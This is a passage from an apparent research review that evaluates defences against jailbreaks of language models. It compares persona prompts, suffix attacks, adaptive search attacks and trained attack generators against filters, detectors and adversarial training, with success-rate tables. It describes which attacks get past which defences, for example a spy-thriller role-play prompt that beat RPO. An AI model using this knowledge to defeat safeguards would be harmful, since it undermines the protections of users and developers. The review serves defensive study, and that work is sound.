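Pratap and colleagues also report that in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the ASR was higher with the defence than without it. The largest rise was 14 points, for SmoothLLM on Phi-4, which they attribute to the defence itself.

The perplexity filter's results give a reason to doubt the significance of SmoothLLM's 14-point rise. According to the audit, the filter's detector did not fire once in 3,000 records, so it should have left the results unchanged. Yet Phi-4's ASR was 13 points lower with the filter than without it. If both changes are treated as results on 100 prompts, the standard test gives p ≈ 0.03 for SmoothLLM's rise and p ≈ 0.02 for this fall, so it would count the fall as significant even though the filter detected nothing.

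According to the audit, a separate "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 of the records. If "filtered" means blocked, this could explain the fall on Phi-4, but the filter was then more active than the claim of zero detections implies. Blocking also could not explain why Gemma's ASR rose from 0% to 5%, because it cannot create successful attacks.

Erase-and-Check, in its original form, also only accepts or rejects a prompt, yet DeepSeek-R1's ASR rose from 0% to 11% when it was in use. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Something else must have differed between the two runs, such as the model's settings, the labelling or how the procedure was implemented. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter together account for five of the 11 reported backfires.

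The audit also counts 91 successful jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was unsafe. The original Erase-and-Check would have blocked these prompts, so either the audit uses "unsafe" in a different sense or it tested a different procedure.

The count of 11 is also skewed because four models started at zero, so in 20 of the 30 combinations the ASR could rise but not fall. In the other ten, where it could do either, it fell in six and rose in four. Pratap and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. After a simple correction for 30 tests, the rise under SmoothLLM is no longer significant, but Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing still is.

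SmoothLLM could still have made Phi-4 easier to jailbreak, since its vote can strengthen a jailbreak that still works after random character changes. But a change of 14 points is weak evidence of this when defences that can only block prompts appear to move the results by 11 to 13 points. Repeating the undefended test several times, or running it with a dummy filter that lets everything through, would show how much the results vary without any defence.

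The audit's main finding is better supported than its claim about defences backfiring. Granite still gave harmful answers to at least 28% of the prompts under every defence, and even if that figure were off by 13 points, the protection would not be good. The evidence comes from one weakly protected model, with some support from Phi-4.

The results for the conversation monitor are harder to interpret. It raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15% of those that did not, so its alarms did not help identify jailbreaks. But the original work did not specify how the monitor should combine evidence over a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule. This may partly explain why the monitor did so much worse than in its original tests, where its success rate was 93%. They also compare its 42.1% average ASR with the 13.3% for single prompts without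 a defence, but that 28.8-point gap combines the effect of the monitor with that of a different attack. Measuring the monitor's effect would require running the same conversations without it.

### Combined defences

If different defences miss different attacks, using several at once should help. To test this, Luo and Han measured 19 attacks on six undefended models, chose five of the attacks to represent the rest, and used those five to compare 15 defences and their combinations. They used the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors and judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier. Attacks of the same type had the same number of attempts per request.

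Luo and Han's screening included three well-known personas and AmpleGCG, but they used none of these in the defence tests. The table compares these attacks with DSN, which they kept. DSN optimises suffixes to suppress refusals.

| Attack | Attempts | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Developer mode | 5 | 99% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
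| DAN | 5 | 95% | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| AIM | 5 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| AmpleGCG | 15 | 98% | 98% | 16% | 5% |
| DSN | 15 | 93% | 94% | 13% | 2% |

The personas did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude, probably because developers had trained newer models against them, so Luo and Han dropped them. That is a good reason not to use DAN to test defences for those models, but they ran their main defence tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. All three personas had success rates close to 100% on Vicuna, and developer mode still did better than the plain request on GPT-3.5. The screening also covered only a narrow sample of role-play, since all three personas were stock prompts from 2023 and none was fitted to the request or found by an automatic search.

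AmpleGCG did better than DSN on all four models in the table, but DSN had the higher average over all six because it was much stronger on Llama 2 (97% against 19%). The defence tests thus left out AmpleGCG, a trained attack generator, because of results on a model they did not use. This may have made little difference, since both attacks produce suffixes, but the published results are not enough to tell.

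The next table gives the share of requests on which each of the five chosen attacks succeeded against Vicuna. The attacks had between 5 and 80 attempts per request. SequentialBreak, one of the five, hides the harmful request in a series of harmless ones. Two of its three templates use a game as the setting, so the final tests did include some scenario role-play.

| Defence | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
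|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| RPO | 100% | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Self-Reminder | 100% | 59% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, on output | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2, on input | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| WildGuard, on input | 0% | 3% | 2% | 23% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 0% | 3% | 0% | 9% | 43% |
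| Full security pipeline | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

The perplexity filter would look almost perfect if tested only against DSN, but it did nothing against the other four attacks. Without SequentialBreak, Llama Guard's maximum would be 39% instead of 97%. Different attacks expose the weaknesses of different defences, so replacing GCG with any other single attack would not fix these tests.

Combining defences works because one can catch attacks that another misses. For example, Prompt Guard misses most of DSN's attacks, but WildGuard catches them. The full pipeline has two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters. Across Vicuna and GPT-3.5, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the five attacks by an average of 97.4%, and the highest remaining ASR was 7%. It needs extra models with 43 billion parameters in total, adds about two seconds to each answer and lowers a measure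 of answer quality by 9%.

A defence with a high average reduction can still fail often against a particular attack. Luo and Han recommend using Prompt Guard and WildGuard together on systems with little memory, citing an average reduction of 86.7%. Yet with both filters in place, ReNeLLM still succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, and an attacker who knew this would use ReNeLLM.

Luo and Han also tested the combinations on two newer models, with reasoning turned off, using 200 HarmBench requests. With the full pipeline, none of the five attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4 mini. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, SequentialBreak succeeded on 16.5% of the requests and the other attacks on none. With only the two-filter combination, ReNeLLM succeeded on 57% of the requests to Gemini. The full pipeline also rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while neither model rejected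 any without it.

These are the best fixed-attack results in this group, but they depend on which attacks Luo and Han chose. They chose attacks that succeeded on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks suited to a particular defence. Xu and colleagues' results show how large that effect can be. Llama Guard made the strongest attack on the undefended model harmless but did not reduce PAIR's success. Luo and Han's 19 attacks did not include PAIR, and they dropped TAP, a similar method, before the defence tests.

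## Re-tests of published defences by attackers that adapt

Attack success rates (ASRs) are usually much higher in adaptive re-tests of published defences than in the original papers. The increase can have one or more of three causes. The re-test may use a different family of attack, such as a trained attack generator instead of GCG. It may adapt the attack to the defence. It may also have a larger budget, with more attempts per request or a longer search. If the increase comes only from adaptation or a larger budget, it is not evidence that the original test should have included role-play or a trained generator.

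### Early adaptive attacks

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025, first released in 2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion fitted a prompt template to each target model and usually added an optimised suffix. In their main comparison, which used 50 AdvBench requests and a GPT-4 judge, the attack success rate was 100% on every model.

On Llama 2 7B, the template alone never succeeded. Adding a suffix search raised the attack success rate to about 50%, and starting the search from a better suffix raised it to 100%. A tester who tried only the template would have concluded that the model was fully robust. Attacks on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also reached 100%, compared with an earlier best of 61% on different requests. R2D2 was especially vulnerable to a template containing an example of the unwanted behaviour, which its training against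 suffixes had not covered.

### The attack loop in *The Attacker Moves Second*

The largest set of re-tests covers 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. All their attacks repeat four steps:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate prompts.
2. **Score.** The defended system responds, and a scoring function measures how close the response comes to the attacker's goal.
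3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** The attacker uses them to improve the next proposals.

Four kinds of attacker can run this loop. Gradient methods such as GCG replace tokens in the prompt, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write prompts, and search methods use a language model without further training to rewrite earlier candidates. The fourth kind is human attackers, who competed only on prompt injection in this study.

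The earlier attacks PAIR and GCG also fit this loop, but in these re-tests the score comes from the defended system, and the researchers chose a scoring function for each defence. The reinforcement learning attacker's input also included the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. The attacker made five attempts at a request in each session, receiving the response and score after each one. It ran 32 sessions per request, for a total of 160 attempts, many more than most of the fixed attacks in earlier tests had.

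### Results for the two jailbreak defences

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection.

The next table compares the re-test of RPO with the results in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. The original tests used two to six models, depending on the row, so most rows give a range. JailbreakBench is a benchmark of 100 harmful requests.

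| Test | Attack | ASR with RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original, JailbreakBench | GCG | 0% |
| Original, JailbreakBench | PAIR | 0–16% |
| Original, JailbreakBench | Hand-written jailbreaks | 0–70% |
| Original, adapted to RPO | GCG | 0–1% |
| Original, adapted to RPO | PAIR | 0–20% |
| Original, HarmBench | Average of six attacks | 3–30% |
| Re-test, HarmBench | Gradient attack based on GCG | 96% |
| Re-test, HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 98% |

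The original results gave reason to doubt RPO even before the re-test. On Vicuna, it lowered the ASR of hand-written jailbreaks by only nine percentage points, to 70%, even though its training had included such prompts. The headline results were much lower, at 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2.

The original paper also tried adaptive attacks, with little success. Its version of GCG optimised a suffix against RPO for 500 steps and reached a success rate of at most 1%, while the gradient attack in the re-test reached 96%. Both are gradient attacks, so breaking RPO did not require a new type of attack. The gap may come from a larger budget or better tuning, but the two tests also used different requests and may have used different models. The trained attacker raised the highest success rate by only two points, but it has the practical advantage of needing no gradients.

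*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the Circuit Breakers defence and chose its settings using fixed HarmBench attacks. The reinforcement learning attack reached a 100% attack success rate against the defence on HarmBench. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks, the defence on Llama 3 8B had an average attack success rate of 12% and a maximum of 51%.

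An earlier re-test, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), also reached a 100% attack success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models. It used the same kind of attack as the original evaluation, with three changes that included better tuning and several responses per attack. This attack edits the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model rather than the prompt's wording. The paper describes such access as unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, so the reinforcement learning result is more relevant to those models.

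Errors by the judge, the HarmBench classifier, are unlikely to explain the re-test results. The classifier contributed to the attacker's reward, so the attacker could have learned prompts that merely fool the classifier, but Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. A more serious gap is that they do not report how often the same attacks succeed on these models without RPO or Circuit Breakers. If the success rate is also close to 100% without RPO, then RPO provides almost no protection against this attacker, and the attacker may not have needed to adapt to it. They did find that the same types of attack succeeded with and without the prompt-based defences, which is some evidence for this.

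### A trained attacker that used fiction

Nasr and colleagues print one of the prompts that the trained attacker used to get past RPO. It presents the request as material for a spy thriller and attributes the forbidden content to a character in the story, which makes it a role-play attack even though a trained generator produced it.

A single example proves that a trained generator can produce a role-play prompt that defeats RPO. It does not show how common role-play was among the successful prompts, because the researchers chose which one to print. It also does not show that training led the attacker to use fiction, because the attacker started as a capable language model without safety training and may have written stories from its first attempt. To find out, researchers would need to classify a random sample of successful prompts from before and after training.

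The example shows that the two kinds of attack can overlap in a defence test. A strong trained generator may produce role-play that the testers had not listed. But if it produces mostly thriller scenarios, the test provides little evidence about how the defence handles personas, games or other scenarios.

### Why the undefended result matters

Nasr and colleagues give results without a defence for prompt injection. Each cell of the table shows two attack success rates, the first for a fixed attack template and the second for their search attack, which had up to 800 queries per scenario.

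| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 28% / 99% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 99% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 1% / 61% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 23% / 95% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template failed every time, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Search raised the attack success rate from 0% to 75% both without a defence and with PromptGuard, so the rise with PromptGuard should not be attributed to defeating it.

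PIGuard lowered the search attack's ASR by 26 to 39 points, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. Reporting only the 71% would have left out both effects.

The re-test of MELON is one of the few that directly measure how much an attacker gains from knowing how the defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Even the attacker without it received feedback from the defended system, so the 19-point difference measures only what explicit knowledge added.

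### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield reads a model's internal states and computes two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high enough. Another component edits the internal states to steer the model towards a safe response. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against versions of GCG adapted to the two scores.

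Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found neither a detailed description nor public code for that adaptive attack, so they built their own. They assumed full knowledge of the model and the defence, and allowed up to 600 search steps for each of 100 HarmBench requests. They report the ASR as a share of the suffixes the search produced. The last column converts it to a share of all 100 requests.

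| Aim of the search | Suffixes produced | ASR among suffixes | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Evade the detector | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

All three versions use the same kind of search with the same limit, so the rise from 6 to 47 is good evidence for the effect of adaptation. A larger budget cannot explain the rise, since the version with both aims needed only about 40 steps on average. The comparison is imperfect because the versions that targeted the detector also had a different stopping rule. Derya and Sunar conclude that a successful attack needs both aims, but the last column gives little support for this, since the version that aimed only to evade the detector broke just as many requests.

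The version of the attack with both aims still succeeded on 27 requests when JBShield's additional component was switched on. After the detector was recalibrated with different amounts of data, the attack still got past it on 38 to 59 requests out of 100.

Derya and Sunar also built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's states align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how far these numbers are from those of typical prompts:

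d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for a group of typical prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together within the group. With a single number instead of 15, d would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. RTV calculates each prompt's distance from a group of plain harmless prompts and from a group of plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. Plain harmful requests mostly pass this check, so the model itself has to refuse them.

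RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, along with 7% of harmless test prompts. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 515 steps on average, 13 times as many as against JBShield. Most runs reached the 600-step limit without success, so a longer search might succeed more often.

Derya and Sunar tested their own defence against adaptive attacks, which makes their result much more convincing than JBShield's original 0%, but they used only suffix attacks on one model. RTV flagged only 58% of PAIR's prompts and 72% of AutoDAN's, although neither attack was adapted to it, while JBShield flagged 77% and 97%. These figures cannot be converted into ASRs, because a prompt that gets past a detector may still not produce a harmful answer, but they show that readable prompts are a weak point. Derya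 and Sunar did not adapt PAIR, a persona or a trained generator to RTV, so its maximum ASR could be higher than the 7% they measured with suffix attacks.

### What later attempts add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measures how attack success grows over repeated attempts. In its 21 tasks, an attacker tries to make a model reveal a secret, approve something it should reject or produce other prohibited output. The benchmark tests the security of AI agents, not refusals of harmful requests, but its design is useful for testing both.

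Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and received the results of earlier ones, while the target started each round with no memory of them. Each combination of task, attacker and target had five runs, for a total of 945.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
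| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. The ASR was still rising at round 15, so the last row does not show the maximum.

The table alone cannot show whether the attackers learned from their failures or just had more chances. Only 3 of the 945 runs (0.3%) succeeded in the first round. If every later attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 5% of runs, well below the measured 11.4%. But with only three first-round successes, the true first-round rate could be as high as 0.9%, and repetition alone would then give about 13%.

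A separate experiment on three of the tasks gives better evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. Attackers without this history succeeded in none, although they also had 15 attempts. The samples are small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit depended on the attacker. With history, Opus succeeded in 11 of 18 runs and GPT-5.4 in only 2 of 18, so an adaptive test with a weak attacker may give much the same result as a fixed one.

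Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful prompt sequences and replayed them without changes. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the original target but in only 12% on other models. Stored adaptive attacks therefore become fixed attacks when reused on a new target, and testing with them can greatly underestimate how well a fresh adaptive attack would work.

### Separating family, adaptation and budget

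The comparisons above differ in how much they changed at once.

| Comparison | What changed | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, with and without history | Adaptation | 0 to 13 of 36 runs |
| Derya and Sunar, search ignoring or evading the detector | Adaptation | 6 to 47 of 100 requests |
| Nasr and colleagues, knowledge of MELON | Knowledge of the defence | 76% to 95% |
| Jain and colleagues, 1 or 15 rounds | Adaptation and budget | 0.3% to 11.4% |
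| Nasr and colleagues, undefended GPT-5 Mini | Family, adaptation to the model and budget | 0% to 75% |
| Original GCG test of RPO and gradient re-test | Budget or tuning, requests and possibly model | At most 1% to 96% |

The first three rows are clear evidence that adaptation matters, but none involves role-play or a trained attack generator. No row changes only the attack family.

A test could separate all three by adding one change at a time. The figures in this example are invented, and every attack targets the same defended model and uses the same requests and judge.

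| Attack | Attempts per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, prepared without the defence | 100 | 2% |
| Trained generator, prepared without the defence | 100 | 40% |
| Trained generator, trained against the defence | 100 | 70% |
| Trained generator, trained against the defence | 1,000 | 85% |

Here the change of family adds 38 points, adaptation adds 30 and the larger budget adds 15. A paper that reported only the first and last rows could attribute the whole 83-point rise to any one of these changes. The shares also depend on the order in which the changes are made. If GCG trained against the defence reached 65%, adaptation would explain most of the rise and the new family would add little. A complete design therefore also needs an adapted version of the old attack, and the result for each attack on the undefended model. The budget should include attempts made during training, because an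 attacker may have sent thousands of prompts to the defended system before its final 100.

None of the re-tests above includes all of these comparisons. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the most useful missing result is the ASR of a generator trained only on the undefended model. If that ASR were close to 98% or 100%, such a generator would have exposed the weakness without adapting to the defence.

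### Are such strong attackers realistic?

Few real attackers know everything about a defence or can make unlimited attempts. A commercial service can limit queries, ban accounts and link one attempt to the next. In a test by Jain and colleagues on three tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the target model remembered earlier rounds. Rewriting the attacker's instructions for this situation did not help the attacker, and the ASR fell further to 14.8%.

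Nasr and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know a system's design, because designs tend to become known. A defence may still rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as encryption does, but only if they require more than any practical attacker could manage. By this standard, a defence that fails after a day of computing on a cluster of GPUs isn't secure.

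Their query counts support the reply. When the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. These figures cover only prompt injection and leave out scenarios where the search failed, but even a median of 110 queries is far from unlimited. Many attackers also don't need to search, since one person can find a working prompt and share it, as users did with DAN.

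The objection is stronger when the question is how much risk a defence removes in practice. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and a defence that makes an attack take 13 times the resources may deter some others. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget and access. RTV's 7% ASR is for an attacker with the model's weights, full knowledge of the detector and 600 search steps per request. Someone with only a chat window could not run that search, but could send the kind of readable prompt that RTV often misses.

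## Training models against role-play and trained generators

If a defence misses readable jailbreaks, a developer can add them to the model's training, which is called adversarial training. The model may learn to refuse harmful requests however an attacker presents them, or it may learn only to recognise the prompts it has seen. To find out which, testers need to try a family of attacks that was absent from training.

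### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over requests x of [ max over attacks a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here a(x) is the prompt that attack a makes from request x, and the loss L is high when the response is harmful. The inner maximum selects the attack with the highest loss on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Suppose one version of a model has ASRs of 1% and 30% under two attacks, and another has 18% and 20%. The first has the lower average, but the second is better under this objective because its maximum is lower.

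The result of training depends on A, the set of attacks. In the simplest form, A is a list of jailbreaks that researchers prepared before training. Alternatively, an attacker model writes new prompts during training and searches for new weaknesses in the target model as training fixes old ones. A then contains only prompts that the attacker can write, so if the attacker never produces garbled suffixes, the target isn't trained against them.

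Liu, Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the loop in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). They treat training as a game between an attacker and a target, in which a reward model scores each response from −1 to 1 and a plain refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, no prompt has an average score below zero. The target could always refuse and score 0, so its equilibrium score can't be negative, and if any prompt had a negative average score, the attacker would switch to it. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium to extend the guarantee from the average response to every response the target might give. Neither proof shows that real training reaches an equilibrium, and both define "safe" only by the reward model's score.

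### Training on stored attacks

Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to defend the models it had been trained to attack. For each of two models, they generated 2,000 adversarial prompts with the matching AdvPrompter, paired each prompt with a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs for one pass. The table shows ASRs on validation requests and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

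| Model | ASR@6, before and after | ASR@1, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.8% → 3.8% | 43.3% → 0.9% | 47.1 → 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.3% → 1.9% | 58.7% → 0.0% | 59.4 → 59.1 |

These attacks came from the same generator that wrote the training prompts. When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter further against the fine-tuned models, its attacks were about a third as effective as on the original models. A third of the original ASR@1 would be roughly 14% for Vicuna and 20% for Mistral. Much of the apparent immunity therefore disappeared once the generator could adapt. The team tried no other attack family, so it is unclear whether the models learned anything beyond AdvPrompter's style.

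They also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, which can rise even when the MMLU score is stable. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing defence called ASGuard left OpenChat-3.5's MMLU score at about 64 but reduced the share of harmless instructions the model answered from 99.4% to 70.8%.

Obidov and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and learn to strengthen or weaken the output of selected attention heads. They trained their method on 60 harmless prompts and 60 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts split equally among plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. They then tested it on nine kinds of attack, six of them absent from training. OpenChat's rejection rate over all nine rose from 43.2% to 97.4%, and it still answered 97.0% of harmless instructions. This is good evidence that training on a small set of stored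 prompts can protect against some new attacks. But the training set included hand-written jailbreaks, so the result does not show how a model trained without role-play prompts would respond to them.

### Attackers inside the training loop

Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers the rewritten prompt, and a classifier labels the result. The attacker scores by getting a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless prompt, so a defender that refuses everything loses whenever the prompt is harmless.

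The table compares this with training on stored attacks for Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak is a collection of synthetic jailbreaks. The models in the last two rows were also trained on ordinary instruction data to preserve their conversational quality.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% |
| Stored attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% |
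| Stored attacks and ordinary data | 50.5% | 10.4% |
| Self-play and ordinary data | 37.2% | 10.6% |

Self-play alone did much better on both collections, but it lowered the model's win rate on a test of conversational quality from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary data restored that quality but removed the advantage on DAN. For the version Liu and colleagues recommend, the benefit of generating attacks during training therefore depends on the test.

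They also tested the same model against three attacks not used in training. PAIR's ASR fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and the ASR of AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell from 76% but still succeeded 66% of the time.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, who also led the AdvPrompter work, Kulikov and colleagues instead trained separate attacker and defender models together. In their system, AdvGame, a judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. The team tested the trained defenders on HarmBench requests and ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against them.

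| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

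AdvGame's results on PAIR and TAP are the best evidence here that training against one generator protects against other attacks that write readable prompts. The protection is weaker against GCG, which uses garbled suffixes that were deliberately excluded from training. It also doesn't reliably extend to hand-written role-play. On the DAN collection, AdvGame cut Qwen's ASR from 36.3% to 10.3% but Llama's only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

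The rates in the last column are not directly comparable across rows, because AdvGame's defenders were trained against this attacker and Self-RedTeam's models were not. AdvGame's low rates therefore don't show how well its defenders resist unfamiliar attacks. Against Self-RedTeam, the attacker, a trained generator, succeeded on 40.9% of requests to Qwen and 15.9% to Llama. Training a new generator against the finished defender restored many of AdvPrompter's successes, but nobody ran that test on AdvGame's defenders.

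Training the attacker made the Qwen defender more robust, but the quality of the judge mattered at least as much. When the attacker learned only to write in the right format, the defender's ASR was 15.0% on DAN and 16.6% on WildJailbreak, compared with 10.3% and 8.5% when the attacker was fully trained. When the attacker was fully trained but the judge scored responses one at a time, the ASRs were 20.7% and 30.8%.

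### Self-play with personas

Activation capping limits a persona's influence by editing a model's internal states while it runs. Li, Wen and colleagues (*Disentangling Intent from Role*, 2026) pursue a similar aim by changing the model's weights. They hold that a persona may change how a model speaks but should not change whether it responds safely to a harmful request.

The attacker builds on Zhang and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which judges each persona only by its own results. Li and colleagues also give a persona credit for its descendants, multiplied by 0.8 for each generation between them. If a persona succeeded on 20 of 100 requests and its only descendant, a direct one, succeeded on 80 of 100, the parent's estimated ASR is

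(20 + 0.8 × 80) / (100 + 0.8 × 100) = 47%

The search picks parents by this estimate plus a bonus for rarely used personas, which keeps it from settling on one branch too early. The average ASR of the best personas against Qwen2.5-7B reached nearly 90% within 10 generations, while the ordinary algorithm needed more than 25 to reach a similar rate.

The defender's objective holds the model's response to a harmful request constant when a persona is added. For a request q and a persona p, training reduces the divergence

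D = Σ P(y | q) · log [ P(y | q) / P(y | p, q) ]

where the sum runs over possible responses y. The persona-free distribution P(y | q) acts as a fixed teacher, so training cannot reduce D by making the plain response less safe. As a simplified example, suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and refuses 99% of the time without the persona. If it refuses 10% of the time with the persona, D is 2.22. If training raises that to 90%, D falls to 0.07.

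Matching the teacher is useful only if the teacher refuses, so the full objective also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a safe response more probable relative to an unsafe one, and supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 harmless examples. A third of these examples have answers written in a random persona, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.

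Li and colleagues describe repeated rounds of attack and defence but don't report how many they ran. The training data come from 100 personas they selected after the search finished, so the experiment is closer to training on a stored set than the term "self-play" suggests.

They tested the defence with new personas, which the ordinary genetic algorithm had evolved from descriptions of personality types. The table gives the average ASR with these personas over seven sets of prompts, and the average refusal rate over five sets of harmless prompts.

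| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless refused | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| DPO | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 34.0% | – | 20.7% | – |
| Full method without D | 9.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

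Most of the improvement remains without the consistency term D, so it comes mainly from the training data and the two standard objectives. Adding D nearly halves the remaining ASR on Qwen and slightly lowers refusals of harmless prompts on both models. Self-RedTeam, which was not trained on these personas, offered much less protection. General training against a self-taught attacker is therefore a poor substitute for training on personas, at least for these two models.

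The new personas are new examples of the type of attack used in training, since both searches blend and rewrite characters with the same instructions. Two other tests used jailbreaks that training did not include. On the DAN collection, the full method lowered the ASR from 32.9% to 14.0% on Qwen and from 13.3% to 3.2% on Llama. On WildJailbreak, the ASR fell from 45.8% to 24.2% on Qwen and from 12.5% to 2.4% on Llama. Robustness therefore extends to some unseen hand-written and synthetic jailbreaks, though DAN is itself a persona.

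All of these are fixed attacks. Li and colleagues did not run PAIR, GCG or a trained attack generator, and did not report a new persona search against the finished model. Circuit Breakers also held up well against many fixed attacks before an adaptive attack reached 100% ASR, so the low ASRs here may be weak evidence of how well the defended model would resist an attacker who evolves personas against it.

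Earlier work had used the same idea of consistency more generally. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to respond to a jailbreak as it responds to the plain request. A follow-up, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), trains on 100 HarmBench requests with PAIR jailbreaks and tests on another 100 in the same format, so it measures robustness to new requests but not to new kinds of attack.

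### Fine-tuning after safety training

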